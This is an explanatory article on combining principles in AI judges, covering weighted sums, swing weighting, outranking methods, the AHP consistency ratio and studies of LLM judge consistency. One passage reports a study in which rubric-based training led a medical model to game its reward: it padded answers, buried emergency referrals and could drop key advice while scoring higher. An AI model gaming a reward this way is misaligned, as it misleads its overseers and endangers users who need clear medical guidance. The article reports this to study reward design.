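The winner changes from A to B, although the judge's opinion of the two responses has not changed. Dividing the weight of honesty by ten would restore the original result. A weight therefore means nothing without the scale it multiplies. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) compares weights to exchange rates between currencies.

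An obvious remedy is to put all scores on a common scale. Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024), in *Selected Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods and Their Applications to Product and System Design*, recommend this so that criteria with large numbers don't dominate. One method they describe gives the worst option on each criterion 0, the best 1, and the others scores in between.

This makes the ranking depend on which other responses are in the set. If the set contains only A and B from the table, each gets one 0 and one 1, so they tie. Adding a response that scores 0 for helpfulness and 6 for honesty makes B beat A by 1.67 to 1, because A's lead in helpfulness now counts for less. Adding one that scores 7 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty makes A beat B by 1.71 to 1. The added response comes last both times. Each set has a transitive ranking, but a developer who pools verdicts from both sets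 gets "B over A" and "A over B" in the same dataset.

Morton objects that such rescaling is an automatic calculation and does not represent anyone's preferences. He also considers it meaningless to ask how important one criterion is compared with another. No one can say whether saving money matters more than saving lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

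Developers can easily make the same mistake with principles. Suppose response A answers the whole question but gets a date wrong by a day, and response B gets the date right but answers almost nothing. A developer who considers honesty more important than helpfulness weights them at 60% and 40%. If the worst response on each principle scores 0 and the best scores 100, B wins 60 to 40, because A loses as many points for the wrong date as it would for a serious deception.

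Decision analysts avoid this by attaching each weight to a swing, meaning the improvement from a stated worst level to a stated best level. The developer would ask how much correcting the date matters compared with going from almost no answer to a full one. If the correction matters a tenth as much, A wins easily. For a judge that works on many prompts, it makes more sense to fix the levels in advance, for example at "deliberately deceptive" and "fully accurate", than to take them from each new set of responses. The ranking of A and B then doesn't depend on the other responses in the set.

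### When one principle makes up for another

A weighted sum also lets good scores on some principles make up for a poor score on another, and it assumes that the rate of exchange between two principles doesn't depend on how well the response already does. Morton describes a test of this assumption, the Reidemeister condition. Suppose a judge considers a drop in helpfulness from 6 to 5 exactly offset by a rise in honesty from 2 to 3, and also by a rise from 7 to 8. If the rise from 2 to 3 also exactly offsets a drop in helpfulness from 9 to 7, then the rise from 7 to 8 must offset that drop too. If the judge disagrees, no weighted sum can represent its preferences, even if they are transitive.

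It is easy to think of principles that fail the test. For example, extra detail improves an accurate answer but may make a false one worse by making it more convincing. Someone who answers "it depends" to a question about trade-offs may be describing this kind of problem. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, advises analysts not to ignore such answers.

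*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how training can exploit compensation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions, using rubrics (checklists of criteria for a good answer). A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted sum of these marks. The researchers then measured coverage, the score on checklists of the kind used in training. They also measured appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

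Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model's answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long text.

The incentive could be detected before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase typically changed it. A model could therefore leave out the key advice, mention something easy and still get a higher reward.

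Reweighting the rubric did not help; appropriateness was 25.3. With answers 42% shorter, it was 27.1. It rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, when the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. Their full method, which also includes conditions that void a whole group, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8.

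Even that is far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores are still added together, so a response can make up for failing one group by passing others. Language models also did the marking, although two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers too. The damage varied by subject. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered little, and in writing the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. Letting some passes make up for a failure seems to do the most harm when one criterion is critical and many of the others are easy to meet.

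A rubric can give up full compensation and still be transitive. The grouped rubric still gives each response one number, so it cannot produce a cycle. The same is true of multiplying scores. Health economists, for example, multiply years of life by a factor for quality of life because, as Morton points out, an extension of zero years has no value however good the patient's health would be. A developer could similarly multiply helpfulness by accuracy, so that a completely false answer gets no credit for being detailed.

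### How to choose the weights

Multi-criteria decision analysis, the field that studies choices with several criteria, has many methods for choosing weights. They differ in how much information they require from the person setting the weights, and therefore in whether they can detect contradictions in that person's answers.

The simplest method is direct rating, in which someone ranks the principles and then gives each a number. The Government Analysis Function recommends starting with the ranking because people who are asked again tend to give the same ranking but different numbers. The numbers should describe swings, since ratings based only on the names of the principles lead to the mistake with the wrong date. The only check on coherence is whether the numbers follow the ranking, because the rater isn't asked about pairs of principles and so gives no ratios to check against one another.

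Swing weighting makes the ranges explicit. In Morton's example, a buyer imagines a house that is the worst on every criterion: it costs £220,000, is far from the centre, has no character and measures 500 square feet. The buyer considers improving each criterion to the best level on the list, ranks these improvements, and scores each as a fraction of the most valuable one. Cutting the price to £120,000 scores 1, moving to the centre 0.85, growing to 700 square feet 0.5 and gaining character 0.3. Dividing each score by their sum, 2.65, gives weights of 38%, 32%, 19% and 11%.

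A trade-off question can then check one of these answers. The buyer compares a small house at £120,000 with an otherwise identical large one at £220,000. The analyst raises the price of the small house until the buyer has no preference, which happens at £180,000. The buyer has already said that £180,000 is worth 50 points on a price scale where £220,000 is worth 0 and £120,000 is worth 100. The full improvement in size must therefore be worth half the full improvement in price, which agrees with the earlier answer of 0.5. If the buyer had reached that point at £150,000 instead, the two answers would have contradicted each other.

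People do contradict themselves on such questions. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* reports an experiment in which 200 people used four methods to weight criteria for choosing a nuclear waste site. The researchers checked whether each person's rankings agreed with their numbers. The trade-off method was the least consistent, while swing weights and direct ratios were quite consistent. But consistent weights, like consistent verdicts, may still be wrong. The fourth method, which put a price on each criterion, came closest to the weights of managers at the US Department of Energy, although its weights differed most from those of the other three methods.

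If people can rank the swings but hesitate to put numbers on them, a formula can supply the weights. Rank-order centroid weights are the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With N principles, the one in place i gets

wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N).

Other formulas start from the same ranking. For three principles they give:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
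| Rank sum | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Sum reciprocal | 52% | 30% | 17% |
| Rank reciprocal | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Rank-order centroid | 61% | 28% | 11% |

Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, warns that centroid weights can overweight the top criterion if the decision-maker sees the criteria as nearly equal. Which formula performs best depends on the test. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found that centroid weights picked the best option more accurately than the other rank-based formulas it tested. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight methods with weights that people had stated, and the sum reciprocal method came closest on average. None of these formulas can check the ranking itself. If a judge's priorities form a cycle, there is no true ranking to start from, and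 asking the judge only for a list will never reveal the cycle.

The best-worst method requires more comparisons than a ranking but fewer than a full comparison matrix. Someone picks the most important principle (the best) and the least important (the worst), then states, from 1 to 9, how many times more important the best is than each of the others, and how many times more important each of the others is than the worst. According to *The logarithmic least squares priorities and ordinal violations in the best-worst method* (2023), this takes 2n − 3 comparisons for n principles, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. For 16 principles, that is 29 comparisons instead of 120.

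Suppose honesty is the best and tone the worst, with helpfulness in between. If honesty is twice as important as helpfulness and helpfulness four times as important as tone, honesty should be eight times as important as tone. If the answers agree with this, the weights are 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. If the person instead says that helpfulness is three times as important as tone, no weights fit all three answers. The method then looks for the weights w that make the largest error, ξ, as small as possible:

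|w(best) − a × w(other)| ≤ ξ and |w(other) − b × w(worst)| ≤ ξ,

where a and b are the stated ratios. Here the smallest possible ξ is 1/24, with weights of 62.5%, 29% and 8%. A ξ of zero means that the answers are fully consistent, so the method measures its own incoherence.

The check would miss a cycle among three principles in the middle of the list, because every question involves the best or the worst principle. The questions are also about importance in general, without specifying a range. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) describes a later version that uses questions about trade-offs instead.

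Data-driven methods ask nobody anything and calculate the weights from the scores. The entropy method gives more weight to a criterion on which the options differ more. It converts each option's score on criterion j into a share Fᵢⱼ of the total for that criterion and, with m options, computes

Eⱼ = −(1/ln m) × Σᵢ Fᵢⱼ ln Fᵢⱼ.

If all the options score the same, Eⱼ is 1. The weights are proportional to 1 − Eⱼ, so that criterion gets nothing. CRITIC, another common method, first stretches each criterion's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the standard deviation σⱼ by how little the criterion correlates with the others:

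cⱼ = σⱼ × Σₖ (1 − ρⱼₖ).

Suppose a judge gives three responses 7, 8 and 8 for honesty, 6, 7 and 8 for helpfulness, and 2, 5 and 8 for tone. The entropy method gives tone 94% of the weight, helpfulness 5% and honesty 1%. From the same scores, CRITIC gives honesty 54% and the other two 23% each. Neither set of weights reflects how much honesty matters. CRITIC also gives extra weight to a principle that the judge scores at random, because those scores won't correlate with the scores for other principles. Both methods use only the judge's scores, so they cannot detect contradictions in anyone's priorities.

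### Outranking methods

People who reject full compensation often use outranking methods, which compare options in pairs and limit how far a strength can offset a weakness. The two best-known families are ELECTRE and PROMETHEE, and only some of their versions produce a transitive order.

In the basic form of ELECTRE, A outranks B if it passes two tests. First, the principles on which A is at least as good as B must hold a minimum share of the weight, say 60%. Second, B must not be better than A on any principle by more than a fixed margin, called the veto threshold. With a veto on harmlessness, a dangerous response cannot outrank a safe one, however helpful it is. The weights act as votes rather than exchange rates, so a principle's "importance" makes sense without specifying a range of scores. Users often set the weights by arranging cards in order of importance and inserting blank cards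 where the gap is larger. *A multiple criteria methodology for priority based portfolio selection* (2018) combined this card procedure with veto thresholds.

ELECTRE's outranking relation need not be transitive. With weights of 45%, 30% and 25% in the back-pain example, and no veto, A outranks B with 70% of the weight and B outranks C with 75%. But A has only 45% against C, and C has 55% against A, so neither outranks the other if the threshold is above 55%. At a threshold of 50%, C would outrank A, creating a cycle. If no principle has ties, a threshold above two-thirds rules out cycles of three, because each principle can support at most two of the three verdicts. Longer cycles require higher thresholds, such as above three-quarters for cycles of four, so a threshold high enough to rule out cycles in a long list leaves most pairs undecided. Later versions such as ELECTRE III add a step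 that turns the relation into a transitive order, though some pairs may remain unranked.

For every pair of options, PROMETHEE first calculates how strongly the weighted principles favour each one over the other. An option's net flow is the average strength with which it beats the others, minus the average strength with which they beat it. PROMETHEE II ranks the options by net flow, so its ranking is complete and transitive. PROMETHEE I ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well on both averages, so its ranking is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. In the simplest form of PROMETHEE, where any lead on a principle counts in full, however small, the net flows in the example are 0.15 for A, 0.05 for B and −0.20 for C.

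That ranking depends on B being present. Without B, C beats A by 55 to 45. Vargas, in *Comparison of Three Multicriteria Decision Making Theories*, lists this as a basic difference between the methods, since multiattribute utility theory requires the order of two options to stay the same when the rest of the list changes and outranking methods do not. PROMETHEE still lets strength on one principle offset weakness on another, because it caps each principle's contribution to a comparison but adds the contributions together, and it has no veto. ELECTRE has a further disadvantage for training a chatbot, because it produces an order and not a reward score. A developer who mainly wants the veto can more simply discard responses below a minimum score and then apply a weighted sum to the rest.

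### What the total can hide

The main objection to weighted sums is that they produce a transitive ranking whether or not the judge's opinions are coherent. A response that is mediocre on every principle may get the same total as one that is excellent on one principle and terrible on another. The ranking can also hide mistakes. The UK guidance with the car example, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, lists one option's score on a criterion as 40 but uses 80 to calculate the totals. Both scores give transitive rankings, but a small change in the weights moves that option from second place to first only if its score is 80. Contradictory priorities can be hidden too. To illustrate the Analytic Hierarchy Process, Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah use three objectives whose stated priorities form a cycle, and still obtain weights of 36%, 29% and 35%.

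A tester can find such contradictions only by asking the judge about the same responses in another way. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues had judges score each response on its own from 1 to 5 and also compare responses in pairs. The scores conflicted with the comparisons in 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Rounding explains some of these conflicts, but probably not all of them. A pair counted as a conflict if the judge gave both responses a 4 but preferred one, or gave them different scores but declared a tie. To get finer scores, the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. This cut the conflicts to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only to 23% for GPT-4o.

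Asking about one principle at a time did not remove the conflicts. In a separate sample of 120 questions, three judges scored and compared responses for factuality, coherence and helpfulness individually. On average, their scores and comparisons conflicted for 46 to 52% of pairs. A weighted sum of these judges' scores could therefore give quite a different ranking from their direct comparisons on the same principles. These figures don't show that narrower questions are worse, because the sample was different. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

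Newer models have similar trouble with prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a person wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for an item. They also showed the models two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

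The answers to both should be consistent. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $260 for a room that costs $200 and up to $330 for one that costs $250. The person gains $60 from the first room and $80 from the second, so the second could cost $20 more before the two were equally good. Ford and colleagues tested whether any assignment of values to the items could reproduce the average answers. They assumed only that the benefit of an offer is the item's value minus its price. They divided 300 questions into nine groups by type of item and description of the person, and each model answered every question 15 times.

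For five models, Ford and colleagues rejected consistency with a single set of values in all nine groups, and for Qwen 3.6 27B they rejected it in four. The typical error after the best possible fit was 2 to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45% for hotels. The direct comparison differed significantly from the difference between the two separate valuations in 42 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13% of cases, so most of the contradictions were about how much better an offer was, not which was better.

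The experiment did not test judges applying principles such as honesty, and pricing a hotel room is a different task from comparing two responses. People's stated prices also change with how the question is asked, and Ford and colleagues did not measure whether models are less consistent than people. But a developer still faces the same problem. Scores from separate questions always produce a transitive ranking, yet in some cases the judge would reverse the order of two options if asked to compare them directly. Asking the judge both kinds of question about a sample of pairs would show how often that happens.

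## What does the AHP consistency ratio measure, and does it work for AI judges?

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) weights principles by comparing every pair. Weighting n principles requires only n − 1 comparisons, between one principle and each of the others, and AHP uses the extra answers to check whether the person or model contradicts itself. The mathematician Thomas Saaty published the method in 1977. Its measure of contradiction, the consistency ratio, became the usual test for accepting comparison matrices, and several teams applied it to language models in 2026. The ratio measures how well one set of weights fits the stated strengths of preference, not whether the verdicts contain a cycle.

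### From comparisons to weights

Each answer is a number from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). In the best-worst method example, honesty is twice as important as helpfulness, helpfulness is three times as important as tone, and honesty is eight times as important as tone. These three answers go above the diagonal of a comparison matrix, and each entry below the diagonal is the reciprocal of the one opposite.

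| | Honesty | Helpfulness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Helpfulness | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tone | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1 |

The entry in row i and column j is aᵢⱼ. The matrix is consistent if aᵢₖ = aᵢⱼ × aⱼₖ for every three principles i, j and k. This one isn't, because 2 × 3 is 6 and the judge answered 8.

In a consistent matrix, every entry is a ratio of two weights, aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ. If we multiply each entry in row i by the weight of its column and add up the results, we get

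Σⱼ aᵢⱼwⱼ = Σⱼ (wᵢ/wⱼ)wⱼ = n × wᵢ.

So multiplying the matrix by the weights gives the same weights, n times larger. Mathematicians call a list of weights like this an eigenvector of the matrix, and n its eigenvalue.

If the answers are inconsistent, no weights reproduce them all. Saaty's method uses the only set of positive weights, adding up to 1, that multiplying by the matrix scales by the same factor. These weights are the principal eigenvector, and the factor is the largest eigenvalue, λ. To find the weights, a computer starts with equal ones, calculates the weighted sum of each row, rescales the sums to add up to 1, and repeats the process with these new weights until they stop changing. In the example, honesty gets 62.8%, helpfulness 28.5% and tone 8.6%.

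### The ratio and its limit

The largest eigenvalue equals n if the matrix is consistent and exceeds n otherwise. Saaty's consistency index is

CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1).

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the index is half the average of ε + 1/ε − 2 over all pairs, where ε is the stated answer for a pair divided by the ratio of its final weights. An answer that is off by a factor of 2 adds 0.5 to the sum, while one that is off by 10% adds less than 0.01, so small errors hardly affect the index.

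Larger matrices tend to have a higher index even when their entries are random. Saaty therefore defined the consistency ratio as the index divided by the random index, which is the average index of random matrices of the same size. The random index is 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four, 1.12 for five and 1.24 for six. In the example, λ is 3.009, so the index is 0.0046 and the ratio is 0.008.

Saaty accepted matrices with a ratio of up to 0.1. *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (2020) explains the limit as a tenth of the inconsistency of a totally random matrix. It is a convention, and with three items it is quite a generous one. Let d be the indirect comparison of A with C divided by the direct one, aₐᵦ × aᵦ꜀ / aₐ꜀, and let t be its cube root. Then

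λ = 1 + t + 1/t,

so the ratio depends only on d. It stays below 0.1 as long as the two comparisons differ by a factor of no more than about 2.8. A judge that rates A twice as good as B, and B twice as good as C, could rate A anywhere from 1.5 to 9 times as good as C and still pass.

### One matrix at a time

A full AHP analysis of responses uses one matrix to compare the principles and, for each principle, another matrix to compare the responses under it. Each of these response matrices gives every response a share of the credit. A response's final score is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by the weight of the principle. With three principles and five responses, there are four matrices and 33 comparisons.

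A response matrix's consistency ratio measures contradictions within one principle, and the principle matrix's ratio measures contradictions about which principle matters more. No ratio covers the step that combines the matrices. In the back-pain example, all three rankings could have a ratio of zero even though a majority vote among them forms a cycle. AHP avoids that cycle because its last step is a weighted sum.

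The shares that go into the sum depend on the other responses in the set, much as rescaled scores do, so adding an option can reverse the order of two others. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear pointed this out in 1983. Suppose a judge compares responses under two equally important principles, and its answers fit these numbers exactly:

| Response | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
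| C | 1 | 4 |

With only A and B in the set, A gets 25% of the credit for honesty and 80% for helpfulness, an average of 52.5%. B averages 47.5%, so A ranks first. When C is added, A gets 22% for honesty and 44% for helpfulness, an average of 33%, while B gets 67% and 11%, an average of 39%. B now ranks above A, although C is no better than A on either principle and the judge still compares A with B exactly as before. The order changes because C takes almost half of the credit for helpfulness, where A is strong, but little of the credit for honesty. Every matrix is perfectly consistent, so the consistency ratios are all zero despite the reversal.

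*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) reviews the dispute that followed. Saaty and Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that reversals are not necessarily undesirable, because a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. Critics such as James Dyer thought many reversals violated the principle that an irrelevant third option should not affect the preference between two others.

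Saaty and Vargas also proposed the ideal mode, which divides each score by the best score under the same principle instead of by the total. In the example, A then gets 67% and B 62.5%, with or without C. The order can still change if a new response becomes the best under some principle. For example, a new response twice as helpful as A would reduce A to 42% and B to 56%, putting B ahead of A.

Saaty's defence makes sense for goods that are worth more when they are rare. It is harder to apply to AI judges, because a response doesn't become less helpful when a model produces another like it. Models often give several similar answers to the same prompt, so a developer who compares responses with AHP should at least use the ideal mode. Most of the AI systems described below avoid the problem by using AHP only to weight the principles and scoring each response separately.

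### Orders that fail and cycles that pass

Many judges only say which of two items is better or more important, not by how much. To fill a comparison matrix from such verdicts, a developer has to give every win the same strength, such as 3. The ratio then depends heavily on that choice. With three items and a random index of 0.58, it comes out as follows:

| Verdicts | Strength of each win | Direct and indirect comparisons differ by a factor of | Ratio | Result at 0.1 |
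|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | Pass |
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | Fail |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.06 | Pass |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 2 | 8 | 0.43 | Fail |
| A ties with B, B ties with C, A over C | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | Pass |

The order in the second row is transitive, but it fails because the first two wins imply that A is nine times as good as C, while the matrix entry for that pair is 3. Transitive orders of six or ten items also fail when every win is coded as 3, with a ratio of about 0.11. The cycle in the third row passes because its wins are weak.

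With three items, the ratio works better on stated strengths, which it was designed for. The weakest win on Saaty's whole-number scale is 2, so every cycle of three has a ratio of at least 0.43 and fails. Giving every win a strength of 2 also separates orders from cycles if there are no ties. With ties, the first and last rows of the table get the same ratio, although the first is a proper ranking and the last fits no ranking. *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties* (2024) notes that contradictory preferences imply inconsistent strengths, but strengths can be inconsistent without contradictory preferences. A ratio of exactly zero therefore rules out cycles, but a ratio above zero doesn't show that there is one.

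In larger matrices, strong cycles can pass too. Suppose a judge considers honesty twice as important as harmlessness, harmlessness twice as important as helpfulness, and helpfulness twice as important as honesty. These three answers alone have a ratio of 0.43. If the judge also rates tone, brevity and formatting as equal to each other and each a third as important as any of the first three, the ratio falls to 0.04, even though the cycle is still there. Adding only tone and brevity would reduce it to 0.07. The ratio falls because the index is an average over all pairs, so the consistent comparisons dilute the contradictory ones.

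The matrix still passes with a second cycle. If tone also beats brevity, brevity beats formatting and formatting beats tone, each by a factor of 2, λ is exactly 6.5, the index is 0.1 and the ratio is 0.08. The weights are 25% for each of the first three principles and 8.3% for each of the others, which doesn't show that the judge's priorities contain two cycles.

*Problem of inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method* (Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden, 2002) showed that a contradictory matrix can pass the consistency test, and proposed an algorithm that looks for contradictions directly. A simulation study quoted in *On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* (2015) found that as matrices get larger, fewer pass the test, but those that pass contain more contradictory judgments. The study concluded that Saaty's test "could be unreasonable".

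Mazurek and Calvo give an example from NASA, which asked astronauts to compare 20 features of a planned space station near the Moon, two at a time, and to say which was more important or declare a tie. NASA's manual codes a win as 2 and a tie as 1. For the first six features, the consistency ratio is 0.0796, which passes. Yet nine of the 20 triples among these six features contain a contradiction involving a tie. For instance, the astronauts put an additional WCS above an additional galley and the galley above trash removal, but tied the WCS with trash removal. In seven of the nine, as in this one, the first feature beats the second and the second beats the third, but the first and third tie. A threshold for "about equal" cannot explain these seven, because the gap between the first and third should be the largest of the three.

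The coding also affects the ranking, even though the astronauts' verdicts stay the same. When a win is coded as 2, the eigenvector method ranks trash removal slightly above a room table. When a win is coded as 6, it ranks the table higher, and the consistency ratio rises to about 0.63. Each of these two features won two of its comparisons with the other five, lost two and tied one, so there is little evidence for ranking one above the other, although the astronauts preferred the table when they compared the two directly.

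Mazurek and Calvo prove that this kind of reversal cannot happen if the weights are the geometric means of the rows, a common alternative to the eigenvector. With geometric means, strengthening every preference in the same proportion raises all the weights to the same power, which keeps their order. In the NASA case, the table and trash removal tie at every strength under this method.

### Indices that locate the contradiction

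The consistency ratio is a single number for the whole matrix, so it doesn't show which answers to reconsider. Other indices do, though they don't all locate the same thing. The choice of index can also change how inconsistent a matrix appears. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2015) compared two indices on 2,000 matrices and found some that one index rated extremely inconsistent and the other rated almost consistent.

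Waldemar Koczkodaj's index, published in 1993, scores a matrix by its most inconsistent triple. If the direct and indirect comparisons in that triple differ by a factor of d, with d at least 1, the matrix's value is 1 − 1/d. *A Geometric Framework for the Inconsistency in Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) notes that this makes it possible to locate the inconsistency. Adding consistent principles also doesn't lower the value, so the cycle of honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness has a value of 0.875 however many the developer adds. The drawback is that one careless answer can give a large matrix a high inconsistency value, even if the other answers are consistent.

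The geometric consistency index belongs to the method that takes geometric means of the rows. These weights minimize the sum of the squared errors

(ln aᵢⱼ − ln(wᵢ/wⱼ))²

over all pairs, and the index is this sum divided by (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. Each pair has its own error, so a developer can list the answers that fit the weights worst. In the matrix with two cycles, the six comparisons inside the cycles each have an error of ln 2 in size and the other nine fit exactly. The index still averages over the matrix, so its overall value can hide a cycle, but the list cannot. Kazibudzki (2016) reports that Saaty nevertheless considered the eigenvalue index both necessary and sufficient for capturing inconsistency.

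Neither index solves the problem with fixed strengths, because with three items both depend only on d, as the consistency ratio does. The transitive order coded with strength 3 has a Koczkodaj value of 0.67, and the cycle coded with strength 1.3 has a value of 0.54, so the cycle again looks more consistent.

HodgeRank, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced, comes closer. It gives each item a score s so that the differences between scores match the pairwise data Y as closely as possible. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies it to language models, writes the quantity to be minimized as

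Σ wᵢⱼ((sⱼ − sᵢ) − Yᵢⱼ)²,

where wᵢⱼ can be the number of times someone compared i with j. That paper uses differences in win rates for Y. If Y contains the logarithms of the strengths and every pair counts equally, the scores are the logarithms of the geometric-mean weights. If Y contains log-odds, they fit perfectly only when the verdicts follow a Bradley–Terry model.

The scores account for the part of the data that a ranking can explain, and what remains is cyclic. HodgeRank splits this remainder into cycles around triples and cycles around longer loops. The second kind appears only if some comparisons are missing, for example when a judge has compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but neither A with C nor B with D. Koczkodaj's index could not detect a cycle in this example because it is calculated from complete triples, and there are none.

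A developer can then calculate what share of the total (the sum of the squared values of Y) is cyclic. The fixed strength cancels out, so with three items the share is always 11% for a transitive order and 100% for a cycle. The share needs a baseline because even a transitive order of six items has a cyclic share of 22%, and this figure approaches a third as the number of items grows. NASA's six features have a share of 55%, compared with that baseline of 22%, which reveals a problem that the consistency ratio did not. But strong, consistent comparisons can lower the share, which is only 21% in the matrix with two cycles.

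A program can check the verdicts for cycles by examining triples directly, without assigning strengths or computing any of these indices. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends such checks to verdicts with ties. The indices are useful when a judge states strengths and someone wants to know how consistent those strengths are with one another.

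### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of the consistency ratio with a language model. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, assigns weights to the criteria in a rubric. A verifier model checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. With equal weights, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one by meeting trivial criteria. In one of their examples, a response that names the wrong capital of France beats the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

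To set the weights, a second model is given the user's prompt and the full rubric, and picks which of two criteria should count for more, or neither. The system presents each pair in both orders and records a win only if the model picks the same criterion both times. Otherwise it records a tie. All wins have the same strength, and the weights come from the principal eigenvector of the resulting comparison matrix.

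If the consistency ratio exceeds a threshold, the model compares every pair again, given all the earlier verdicts and reasons. It is instructed not to invent a preference just to remove a conflict. The new matrix replaces the old one only if its ratio is lower. The main experiments allowed one revision and used GPT-4.1 to set the weights and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the verifier.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, each made up of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. These are the percentages of pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with ties counted as half:

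| Benchmark | Equal weights | Pairwise weights, no revision | Pairwise weights with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench (Chat-Hard) | 80.5 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (Precise-IF) | 72.0 | 75.2 | 76.2 |

The complete method also beat seven other ways of setting weights on every benchmark, though sometimes narrowly. On Chat-Hard, it beat the best alternative, which scored 81.6%, by only 0.2 points. Most of the improvement came from the pairwise comparisons, which added 1.9 points on average. The check and revision added 0.8. They helped most on Chat-Hard, where they raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.8%, or about six more correct answers out of 456 pairs. They made no difference on JudgeBench. When the model made all the pairwise comparisons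 in a single query instead of one at a time, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights, even though the check was still in place.

Yang and colleagues chose the strength and the threshold separately for each benchmark, which could account for some of the smaller leads. The choice of strength probably matters little, because every value they tried from 2 upwards beat the strongest competing method on average over four benchmarks. The threshold matters more. Accuracy generally rose as they lowered it and the model revised more matrices, while at high thresholds the benefit of revision disappeared. This may mean that revision helps with most matrices, and that a high ratio doesn't identify the ones that need it. A comparison with revising randomly chosen matrices would help to settle this.

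Yang and colleagues acknowledge that transitive verdicts can count as inconsistent under a fixed strength. They prove that the eigenvector still puts the criteria in the right order, so these false alarms don't directly distort the ranking. But they can trigger a revision, and the rule for accepting the new matrix favours ties. If a model ranks three criteria A, B and C without contradiction, and wins are coded as 3, the ratio is 0.12. If the revision then rates B and C as equally important, the ratio drops to zero and the system accepts the new matrix, even though the change removed no contradiction and lost information. A model that rated all the criteria equal would always pass, and would produce the equal weights that the method is supposed to improve on.

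A fixed strength also limits how far apart the weights can be. If every win has strength s, no criterion can get more than s² times the weight of another, and an essential criterion that beats several minor ones that tie with each other gets only s times the weight of each. In the example about France, a strength of 2 would give the correct answer the same weight as the heading and closing together, so the two responses would tie. With a strength of 3, the correct answer would outweigh those two, but four minor criteria together could still outweigh it. A developer who wants an essential criterion to outweigh any number of minor ones has to let the model choose the strengths or use a separate rule.

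The weights also helped in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models by reinforcement learning, using the rubric scores as rewards. The smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with the new ones. The strongest model's rose from 42.1% to 43.7% and 46.4% with the same two sets of weights. The new weights gave the best result on 14 of 15 measures. The experiments didn't include a version without revision, so they don't show whether the consistency check contributed to the improvement over equal weights. GPT-4.1 both set the reward weights and judged the trained models, which may have favoured the method.

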